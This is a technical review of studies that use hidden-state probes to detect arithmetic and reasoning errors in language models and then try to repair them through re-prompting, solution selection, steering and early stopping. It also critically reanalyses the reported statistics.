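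A probe could also take a shortcut by learning the normal range of values for each template. The 500 problems come from twelve templates, so a test problem shares its template with about 40 others, most of them in the training data. A result ten or sixty times too large would then stand out. Off-by-one errors are harder to explain this way, but if most correct results are round numbers, adding one could make those errors detectable too. Holding out whole templates would test both possibilities.

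Researchers could use the sums Gemma gets wrong to test directly whether a probe detects wrongness or surprise. For each sum, they could write one text with the correct result, which Gemma does not expect, and another with the wrong result Gemma would have written. A probe for wrongness should flag the second text, while a probe for surprise should flag the first. Until someone runs this test, the safest interpretation of the 0.985 to 0.997 results is that activations reflect whether a value fits the calculation before it.

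### Whether a planted error spoils the answer

The near-chance AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting spoiled answers is weaker evidence than it appears, because at most 27 answers per standard model could have been spoiled. An answer counts as spoiled if the model is right after the clean text and wrong after the corrupted one. Each standard model processed 258 texts (86 problems in three versions) and answered only 23% to 31% of the clean versions correctly.

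With 27 spoiled answers among 86, a useless probe would typically score between 0.37 and 0.63. A moderately informative probe could easily score as low as 0.53 by chance.

The comparison group is also mixed. It includes every problem that the model got wrong in both versions, so the test does not compare successful answers with failed ones. Qwen3-4B in standard mode answered 25 clean problems and 24 corrupted ones correctly. At least 37 of its "unspoiled" answers were therefore wrong.

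There is still a good reason to expect the probe to predict the outcome poorly. Training pushes it to score all corrupted texts high, whatever happens afterwards, so the remaining differences between their scores may be unrelated to the outcome. Goel and colleagues predicted before the experiment that a signal lasting several steps would be a better warning than a single high score, but neither measure separated spoiled answers from the rest. They did not train a new probe on spoiled answers, which would show whether the activations contain information about the outcome.

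The comparison between Qwen3-4B's two modes is clearer. With extended reasoning on, the model answered one of the 86 corrupted problems correctly, compared with 24 when it was off, yet the probe's AUROC changed by only 0.001. The probe evidently responds to the text the model has read and is nearly unaffected by how well the model then performs. Accuracy on clean problems also fell by more than half, so the planted errors cannot be the only cause of the drop in accuracy.

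### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought. It often reaches an answer, checks it and tries another approach, so one solution can contain several answers to the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct.

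They cut the text wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the reference answer. The probe read the last layer's activation at the end of each piece. They chose between a linear probe and a small neural network by searching over settings, and many of the selected probes were linear.

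The study covers six models and four sets of problems. Besides GSM8K, these are MATH and the harder AIME, both drawn from mathematics competitions, and KnowLogic, which tests logical reasoning. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a majority baseline estimated from the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report:

| Problems | AUROC | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline |
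|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 77% | about 71% |
| MATH | 0.84 | 80% | about 70% |
| AIME | 0.80 | 85% | about 88% |
| KnowLogic | 0.67 | 62% | about 55% |

The probe's accuracy on AIME is the highest in the table, but labeling every answer wrong would have scored higher, because about 88% of the model's intermediate answers there were wrong. The AUROC of 0.80 shows that the probe still ranked answers usefully. On GSM8K, the probe for the model QwQ-32B reached 83% accuracy while accepting 99% of the correct answers and nearly all of the wrong ones.

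Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a probe's scores match actual success rates. If a well-calibrated probe gives 100 answers a score of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct. The usual measure sorts the answers into groups by score and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average score}_b\big|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers. On GSM8K this calibration error was between 0.01 and 0.05 for all six models. The paper describes the errors as below 0.1 throughout, but six of its 24 values are 0.10 or higher, four of them on AIME.

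Calibration can also fail on a new dataset. For the Llama model, a probe trained on MATH still had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, but its calibration error was 0.28. Its scores still helped separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but they could no longer be used as probabilities.

To see how early the signal appears, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on activations at the ends of paragraphs before the next answer. For the Llama model on MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway and 74% near the end, compared with a peak of 79%. The estimated majority baseline for complete pieces is about 70%, so accuracy alone is little evidence that the probe can predict the outcome in the first half. AUROC also rose towards the end of the piece.

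Earlier answers in the same solution could explain part of any early signal. The Llama model's MATH solutions contained more than six pieces on average, and a piece that starts by checking a correct answer will probably end with the same answer. A probe could then predict whether the next answer is correct by detecting whether the previous one was. Testing only pieces that come before the first answer would remove this shortcut.

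Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker signal in an ordinary Llama model of the same size, and suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens it. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a reasoning model's activations changed more from token to token in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, especially near the end, while a model without reasoning training showed little difference.

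But the weak result may be specific to the probe. Zhang and colleagues read only the last layer, whereas Yuan and colleagues probed a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and obtained 0.811 on problems from the same MATH collection, close to the reasoning model's 0.84.

### Final answers in shorter solutions

For each of the nine models that Yuan and colleagues probed, the table gives the share of problems solved, the cross-validated AUROC on the 100 training problems and, where they report it, the AUROC on 200 others:

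| Model | Solved | Cross-validated | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

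Qwen2.5-3B's held-out score of 0.956 is well above the others, which range from 0.724 to 0.852. The smallest model's score fell from 0.918 in cross-validation on 100 examples to 0.724 on new problems, so cross-validation on a sample this small can substantially overstate performance.

Oddly, the 72-billion-parameter model solved only 33% of the problems, while the 7-billion-parameter version solved 62%. This is probably because Yuan and colleagues limited solutions to 512 tokens. A model that writes long solutions would often reach the limit before giving an answer, and those solutions would count as wrong. Since finished solutions end with a line that gives the answer and unfinished ones stop in the middle of a step, a probe at the last token could learn to tell them apart without detecting any mistake.

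This might also explain a discrepancy in the results for Qwen2.5-3B. One table gives an AUROC of 0.953 for complete solutions on 200 problems, and another gives 0.800 on 89 cases. The gap is too large to be sampling error alone, and the paper does not explain how the 89 were chosen. Suppose that a share $\tau$ of the wrong solutions stopped early and the probe recognised all of them, while it separated the remaining wrong solutions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.80. The total would be

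$$\text{AUROC} = \tau + 0.80\,(1-\tau),$$

which reaches 0.95 if three quarters of the wrong solutions are unfinished. Repeating the analysis on finished solutions alone would settle the matter. Until then, 0.80 is the safer estimate of how well the probe detects mistakes in reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues found that the probe had an AUROC of 0.787 on the first step, compared with 0.590 for a logistic regression on the words of that step, weighted by how distinctive they are. They conclude that the activations contain a warning that is absent from the text.

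The word-based classifier is too weak to support that conclusion, because it ignores word order and cannot check whether a step makes sense. A language model that read the first step would be a fairer baseline. The two scores may also come from different sets of cases, since the paper lists 89 cases for the probe and 200 for the word-based classifier.

In one of the paper's examples, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the task is to find the weekly total. The model wrote 52×5=260, then 260×30=7800. Yuan and colleagues call this an arithmetic error, but both multiplications are correct. The model used 30 days instead of 7, a mistake that a reader can see in the text. Yuan and colleagues' probe gave the solution a score of 0.932, but a detector of incorrect calculations should flag nothing here.

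To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. The size of the difference is Cohen's $d$, the gap between the average scores divided by their standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the equivalent AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

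| Model | Problems with mixed answers | Cohen's $d$ | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for $d$, which does not match these values. For the DeepSeek model, the difference was in the wrong direction (−0.30), but it was not statistically significant, with only 14 mixed problems.

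The probes therefore capture some information about the particular solution, but much less than their overall scores suggest. For Qwen2.5-3B, the equivalent AUROC falls from 0.956 to about 0.65. Much of the original score probably came from recognising which problems the model tends to get wrong.

### Three ways for a long solution to fail

A wrong final answer does not show whether the model could have solved the problem. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, by Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, separates three cases by restarting the model from different points in a solution. They ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 35,854 hard mathematics problems and collected 144,000 solutions from each model.

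They divided every solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. For each wrong solution, they had the model generate continuations, called rollouts, from the start of the problem and from about 60% of the steps, usually eight from each. The share of rollouts from step $t$ that end in the correct answer, $\hat p_t$, estimates how likely the model is to succeed from that step.

A low rate at one step might be temporary, so they also considered everything that came later in the same solution:

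$$V_t^* = \max_{t'\ge t}\hat p_{t'}.$$

They treat a solution as unrecoverable from the first step at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. The following made-up success rates illustrate the three types:

| Failure type | Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derailed solution | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Near miss | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

In a capability gap, the model has almost no chance of succeeding from the start. A near miss ends wrong, although the model could still have succeeded from every tested point. A derailed solution, which the paper calls a PIT, starts with a reasonable chance of success and later loses it. In the example, the derailing step is step 6, because the success rate recovered after step 2.

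Subhnil and colleagues then trained a probe to predict whether each solution's final answer was correct. This probe is a four-layer transformer with over 15 million parameters, much larger than the probes for single sums, and it takes activations from all steps up to the current one as input. At the last step, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models.

A classifier without access to activations did almost as well as the probe, scoring 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. It used eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, the position of the answer, and the number and length of sentences. Before the experiment, Subhnil and colleagues decided that an advantage of less than 0.05 would not count as evidence that the probe used information from the activations. The probe's advantage was about 0.035.

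That threshold is strict, since the difference was clearly greater than zero. Adding the probe's score to the text features also improved AUROC by about 0.04, so the activations probably add some information that the text features lack.

Such a baseline would naturally include solution length. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested models on problems with whole-number answers. On the hardest items, the median length was about 2,100 tokens for correct solutions, about 2,700 for solutions that gave a wrong number, and about 6,400 for solutions that gave no number, nearly all of which had reached the token limit.

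The probe's performance also depended on the type of failure. Subhnil and colleagues counted a wrong solution as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct:

| Failure type | Share of wrong solutions, 4B | Share of wrong solutions, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Derailed solution | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

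The high miss rates are partly due to the 50% cutoff. Only 17% of the larger model's solutions were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe rates a solution as more likely wrong than right only when the evidence is strong. A lower cutoff for the probability of error would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

The probe misses derailed solutions much more often than near misses, and the cutoff does not explain the difference. After controls for length, difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success, the difference was still 12.5 percentage points for the larger model, but only 3.7 for the smaller one. One possible reason is that the wrong answer is settled in a derailed solution, and the model's activations resemble those seen when a correct answer is settled.

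However, when Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the rollout success rates of wrong solutions, it reversed the order and scored derailed solutions lower than near misses. Near misses are therefore not inherently easier to detect. The two probes read the same activations but differed in their labels and several other training details, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause of the reversal.

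### Finding the step that ruined the solution

To locate the derailing step, a probe has to beat a very simple rule. Derailment usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. For a solution with $L$ steps, the length rule predicts

$$t = \text{round}\big(f(L-1)\big),$$

with a single number $f$ fitted to other solutions. If $f$ is 0.75, the rule chooses step 15 of a solution whose length $L$ is 21. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the true one.

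For the smaller model, Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe directly on the positions of derailing steps, using 8,971 examples. The probe had access to the complete solution, including everything after the derailment. They trained it ten times, with different random starting weights and two weightings of the training loss. On 2,289 new cases, it found the right position 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and no run beat the rule.

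The only probe tested on the larger model was trained to predict rollout success rates. It was right 42.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the length rule.

A probe can score nearly as well as the length rule by learning the same rule. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can partly predict how far a model has progressed through its reasoning. For unusually long solutions, the best accuracy mentioned for identifying the correct tenth of the reasoning was 25.2%, compared with 10% for guessing.

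Position also accounts for most of the drop in the final-answer probe's estimate of success at the derailing step. In the larger model, the estimate was 0.035 lower there than at the solution's other steps, but only 0.005 lower than at steps in similar positions.

Some results suggest that the trained probe picks up information beyond length. The probe and the length rule disagreed on about a third of the cases, and each was right about equally often in those cases. Averaging five versions of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points with one weighting of the training loss and by 1.7 points with the other, though the 1.7-point gain could have been due to chance.

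A mistake in token positions may have hidden a stronger signal. The probe often read an earlier point than intended, and for about half of the solutions, the reading for the last step came from a previous step. The researchers did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

The labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success from some point is 25%, eight independent rollouts will all fail about 10% of the time, and four will all fail about 32% of the time. The researchers labelled 815 derailed solutions twice, with different numbers of rollouts, and 84 received a different failure type the second time. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise matters more than the misread positions. Their result therefore shows that these probes don't succeed easily, but the activations may still contain the information.

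### Ruined solutions and wrong sums

A wrong sum does not always lead to a wrong final answer, because the model may still correct the sum. Rollouts from that step would then often reach the right answer.

A derailing step can also contain no false statement. Suppose a model starts to check hundreds of cases one by one when a short argument is available. Every line may be true, but no continuation finishes within the 4,096 tokens that Subhnil and colleagues allowed, so the success rate drops to zero at the step where the model commits to this approach. A stronger model, or the same model with a higher token limit, might recover from the same text.

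The definition of a derailing step also requires the success rate to stay low for the rest of that solution, which the model cannot always predict when it writes the step. By contrast, the error in 327+471=898 can be identified from the equation alone.

The visible text may not contain the decisive step. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, 434 of 697 incorrect solutions gave an answer that a reader could not derive from the written reasoning.

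The failure to locate derailing steps is therefore not evidence against detectors for single sums, which read activations at a known position and have exact labels. Subhnil and colleagues took one activation from each step of at least 400 tokens, so their probes could easily have missed a signal that was strongest at an equals sign in the middle of a step.

A detector that is good at catching wrong sums may not find the step that ruins a long solution, because it would miss bad plans and misread questions, and it would flag sums that the model later corrects. False alarms also become more likely as solutions get longer. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct sums and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a solution with 20 correct sums.

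## Using a flagged step to correct the answer

Researchers have tried to correct flagged errors by asking the model to try again, by choosing among several attempts, and by changing the activations directly.

### Asking Gemma to redo a step

Sun and colleagues trained their single MLP detector at layer 25 only on isolated sums, then ran it on the 685 written steps. Whenever it flagged a step, they added a short message after Gemma's output and repeated the equation up to the equals sign. For example, after 327+471=898, they would add the message and then 327+471=, and Gemma would write a new result.

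The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. The table shows how many of each ended up right under five messages:

| Message | Wrong steps corrected (of 178) | Correct steps preserved (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| "That step looks incorrect. Let's re-do just this step:" | 21 (11.8%) | 22 |
| "The calculation in this step is incorrect. Let's recalculate:" | 18 (10.1%) | 22 |
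| "That's definitely wrong. The correct calculation should be:" | 16 (9.0%) | 21 |
| An admission of error and a promise to add step by step | 11 (6.2%) | 22 |

The best correction rate, 11.8%, is a share of the flagged errors. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the 685 steps were wrong. If half were wrong, the detector missed nearly half of the errors, and the best message corrected only 6% of all errors (21 of about 343).

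They also counted corrected steps rather than corrected answers. In the flour problem, changing 1987 to 1887 would fix the total only if Gemma also redid the last addition.

The low rate is not surprising, because the second attempt is so similar to the first. Gemma has to anticipate the same carry, and the wrong result is still in the text, where the model can copy it. Even the message about adding step by step is followed immediately by the equation, which leaves no room for the steps. Asking Gemma to add the ones column first would remove the need to anticipate the carry, but Sun and colleagues did not try this.

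### Gains, losses and the missing comparison

The effect of any such method on accuracy depends on two properties of the detector and two of the repair. Let $\pi$ again be the share of wrong cases, $s$ the share of errors flagged and $q$ the share of correct cases passed. If the repair corrects a share $r$ of the flagged errors and breaks a share $b$ of the flagged correct cases, accuracy changes by

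$$\Delta = \pi s r - (1-\pi)(1-q)\,b.$$

The balanced test set makes the second term look unimportant. Assuming half of the 685 test steps were wrong, the detector would flag about 306 of the 590 errors and about 605 correct steps in 10,000 steps at Gemma's ordinary error rate of 5.9%. The best message would correct about 36 of the flagged errors, so the method would reduce total errors only if it made fewer than 6% of the flagged correct steps wrong.

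The best message broke none of the 22, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 13%. The message that calls the step "definitely wrong" broke one of them. At that rate, it would correct about 28 steps in 10,000 and break about as many.

Sun and colleagues did not compare their method with re-prompting every step, or with re-prompting 200 steps chosen at random. If half the steps were wrong and the correction rate stayed at 11.8%, re-prompting 200 random steps would correct about 12 errors and re-prompting every step would correct about 40, compared with 21 for the detector. The errors the detector missed may be easier or harder to correct than the ones it caught, so only an experiment could give the real figures.

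If re-prompting almost never breaks a correct step, the detector is not needed to protect those steps. Its main benefit would then be less computation, since it would send back only about 9% of ordinary steps. Another useful control would be a message that asks Gemma to repeat the step but doesn't mention an error. This would show whether the warning matters or any second attempt works as well.

### The calculator objection

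Checking an addition doesn't require a probe. A calculator can find every wrong sum in the required format and supply the correct result, whereas this method corrects roughly one error in sixteen.

The best reply is that arithmetic is a test bed. Its exact labels make it possible to measure detection and repair properly, and the methods could then be useful for mistakes that no program can check. But there is little evidence so far that they work beyond arithmetic, as this argument requires. Yuan and colleagues applied probes trained on mathematics problems to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and obtained an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55. Probes trained on the science questions reached 0.54 and 0.69 on held-out questions.

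A calculator could also replace the probe in the experiment as a perfect detector, which would set $s=q=1$ and reduce the formula to $\Delta=\pi r$. If $r$ stayed at 11.8%, almost nine in ten errors would still go uncorrected, so a better detector would help much less than a better way to redo the sum.

### Regenerating a step or choosing a continuation

Goel and colleagues compared three ways to respond to a flag in their multi-step problems with planted errors. The first adds an instruction to recheck the work. The second deletes the preceding step, which may contain the planted error, and has the model rewrite it. The third generates four versions of the next step with different amounts of randomness and keeps the one with the lowest error score from the probe. Each method could intervene up to three times per solution.

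On 65 solutions with Qwen2.5-3B, the totals were:

| Response to a flag | Rescued | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to recheck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the preceding step | 21 | 16 | +5 |
| Choose among four continuations | 4 | 1 | +3 |

A rescued solution changes from a wrong final answer to a right one, and a broken solution changes from right to wrong. The paper's abstract lists the recheck instruction among the methods that break correct solutions, but in this breakdown the instruction neither rescued nor broke any.

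Goel and colleagues prefer choosing among continuations because it rarely makes a correct solution wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected four wrong solutions and broke no correct ones. But if the method were equally likely to correct or break a solution, four changes would all go the same way about 12% of the time, and five changes would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 1 about 38% of the time. The method also takes roughly ten times as much compute as ordinary generation. Without a comparison that picks one of the four continuations at random, it is unclear whether the probe's scores helped.

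Regenerating the preceding step had a larger net gain, but it changed more than half of the outcomes, and the difference between the 21 solutions it fixed and the 16 it broke is well within chance. The results also varied by type of error. The method fixed seven solutions and broke one when the planted value had the wrong unit, but it fixed two and broke four when the value used the wrong percentage. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the response according to the type of error, which would require another classifier and far more examples than the 9 to 16 they had of each type.

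After the model regenerated the preceding step, the probe flagged 32–39% of solutions, down from 96–100%, but there was no comparable gain in accuracy. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction the probe reads is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answer. A simpler explanation is that there was little accuracy to gain. The standard models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, and the paper reports that the planted errors lowered accuracy by just 4–8 percentage points, so removing every planted error could hardly have raised accuracy by more than that.

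### Selecting and retrying whole solutions

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe for final-answer errors, and two of them leave the activations alone. In the first, known as best-of-N, the model writes several solutions and the probe picks the one with the lowest error score. With twelve solutions per problem, accuracy was:

| Model | Random choice | Probe's choice | Most common answer | At least one correct |
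|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

The last column shows the accuracy of a perfect selector. The probe was far less accurate than that and did worse than taking the most common answer, even though its AUROC for the 3B model was 0.956. Much of that AUROC probably reflects problem difficulty, which is the same for all twelve solutions to a problem and so can't help choose between them. Selection can work when a probe distinguishes between answers to the same question, as Orgad and colleagues found for some kinds of trivia error.

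The other method is to prompt the model to review its solution and correct any errors. Doing this for every problem lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points in both models. Doing it only when the answer was wrong, which requires a perfect detector, raised accuracy by 1 point.

These results let us estimate repair separately from detection. The 3B model got 40% of the problems wrong, so a gain of 1 point means that $r$ was about 2.5%. When the model reviewed every solution, it should have made the same 1-point gain on the wrong ones, so it must have lost about 4 points on the right ones. That puts $b$ at about 7%. For the 7B model, $r$ was about 3% and $b$ about 6%. Because the models corrected so few of their wrong answers, even a perfect detector could not have made this form of retrying worthwhile.

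### Is the error signal causal?

The remaining two methods change the activations. To steer a model, researchers push its activations in a chosen direction while it writes. Yuan and colleagues took the direction $\hat w$ from their probe's weights and used

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points in the 3B model and 4 points in the 7B model, and the strongest setting lowered it by 6 points in the 3B model.

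One experiment used activation patching on problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, copying activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. Fully replacing the new attempt's activations lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and using an equal blend of the two sets lowered it to zero. In the 7B model, full replacement left accuracy at 33% and the equal blend lowered it to 7%.

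Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal an error but not correct it. Their experiments are too crude to support this. Best-of-N and retrying never change the signal, so they cannot test whether it affects the answer. Patching changes much more than the signal, because an activation also contains information about the current word, the numbers in use and the plan. Two solutions are rarely at the same point after the same number of tokens, so this information often doesn't fit the solution being patched. Blending the two activations equally did more damage than replacing one with the other, which suggests that the mixture disrupted the model in general.

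The steering formula leaves a component of $(1-\alpha)(h\cdot\hat w)$ along the probe's direction. This component is zero at $\alpha=1$, but at $\alpha=8$ it is seven times its original size with the opposite sign. If an activation already pointed towards "correct", strong steering would push it towards "wrong". The probe also learned its weights on rescaled activations, but the paper's simplified code applies them to raw ones without showing a conversion.

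In the patching experiment, however, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the accuracies reported for that model match fractions with a denominator of 15, so the gain may be only two problems. It is too small to show that steering works, but it doesn't fit the claim that every intervention failed.

In a more careful study, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) reached a similar practical result. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a puzzle that involves combining up to six numbers to reach a target. The model can mark a dead end and return to an earlier state. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final expression would be correct.

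The model was small enough for them to test many layers, components, token positions and strengths. They obtained directions from the probe's weights, from the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect solutions, and by directly optimising a vector to make correct answers more likely. On 256 test problems, results for steering the attention heads included:

| Source of the direction | Improved | Worsened |
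|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. It also changed the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, so the vectors affected the model's behaviour. With 256 problems, the test could miss an improvement of 1 or 2 percentage points but would have detected a large one. Nwadike and colleagues' result makes it much less likely that a better-chosen correctness direction would fix many answers, at least in a model like theirs.

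A standard steering intervention can fail even when it targets information that the model uses, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the signal plays no causal role. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) examines cases in which a model writes a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, in the middle of a longer calculation. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the choice of sign was concentrated in the late layers. Yet subtracting a "minus" direction there changed only 10 of 281 wrongly written minus signs. About 15 layers contribute to the sign in this model, and the model favors the sign it writes by an unusually large margin. When the researchers adjusted the strength of the intervention to each case, about half of the signs changed.

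### Detecting an error and knowing the right answer

More basically, a repair needs more information than a detector provides. A yes-or-no flag carries at most one bit. Choosing among eight possible first digits takes up to three bits, and choosing among the 800 results from 200 to 999 takes up to 9.6 bits. Reducing a general "wrong" signal does not determine whether the model's 8 should become a 7 or a 9.

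Sign errors are the easiest to correct because there are only two options. In Llama-3.3-70B, Agarwal and colleagues corrected 21 of 26 wrongly written minus signs in calculus problems by subtracting the minus direction. A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 cases across all models. But subtracting the minus direction also made all 24 correct minus signs they tested in those problems wrong. The direction represents the minus sign, not whether it is an error, so the method needs a separate detector to identify which signs are wrong.

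If a share $P$ of the detector's flags are real errors, the repair has a net benefit only when

$$P\,r > (1-P)\,b, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P > \frac{b}{r+b}.$$

With $r=21/26$ and $b=1$, at least 55% of the flags would have to be real errors. By the estimate above for 10,000 ordinary steps, only about 34% of the arithmetic detector's flags (306 of 911) would be real errors. The steering results also cover only the sign itself. The researchers replayed existing solutions and checked the next token. When the model wrote solutions freely under strong steering, they often ended without a readable answer.

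Štefánik and colleagues corrected some multiplication and division errors by steering activations towards the wave pattern expected for the correct result. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model that counts objects in images. Pushing activations from the direction for the model's count towards the direction for the true count raised accuracy on four synthetic datasets, while pushing them in random directions lowered it. In both studies, the researchers had to know the right answer first. Kadlčík and colleagues reduced addition errors without knowing the answers by adjusting the embeddings of numbers that their probe misread, but their method improves the model's inputs and does not respond to a flagged step.

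A probe for the true digit could supply the correct value without a calculator. On isolated sums, such a probe finds the correct first digit for at least 80% of Gemma's wrong answers. Researchers could steer Gemma towards that digit whenever it differs from the one the model is about to write, but a misreading by the probe could turn a correct digit into a wrong one. Sun and colleagues did not test this method, although their pairs of probes already read both digits.

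For long solutions, the right response also depends on why the model failed, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* points out. A new attempt may fix a near miss, while a solution derailed by a bad step has to restart from before that step. Neither is likely to help if the model had almost no chance of solving the problem. Detection and repair may still use some of the same information, since *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) links a graded confidence signal inside the model to both.

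### Stopping early

Some uses of a detector don't involve correcting an error. Zhang and colleagues used their probe to decide when a reasoning model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, should stop reasoning about a problem from MATH. As soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being correct, they cut off the reasoning and took that answer as final.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
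|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 88.6% | – |
| Probability above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probability above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The difference between 88.6% and 88.2% is about two problems in a test set of 500. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe using the same number of tokens. A stronger baseline would stop once the model had given the same answer twice in a row, which requires no access to activations.

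Nwadike and colleagues raise two doubts about this result. MATH was public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly be detecting memorised answers. The experiment also capped solutions at 10,000 tokens. When Nwadike and colleagues ran a related 7-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME problems, 56.7% of its solutions exceeded that limit, so the savings on MATH may not carry over to problems that are hard for the model.
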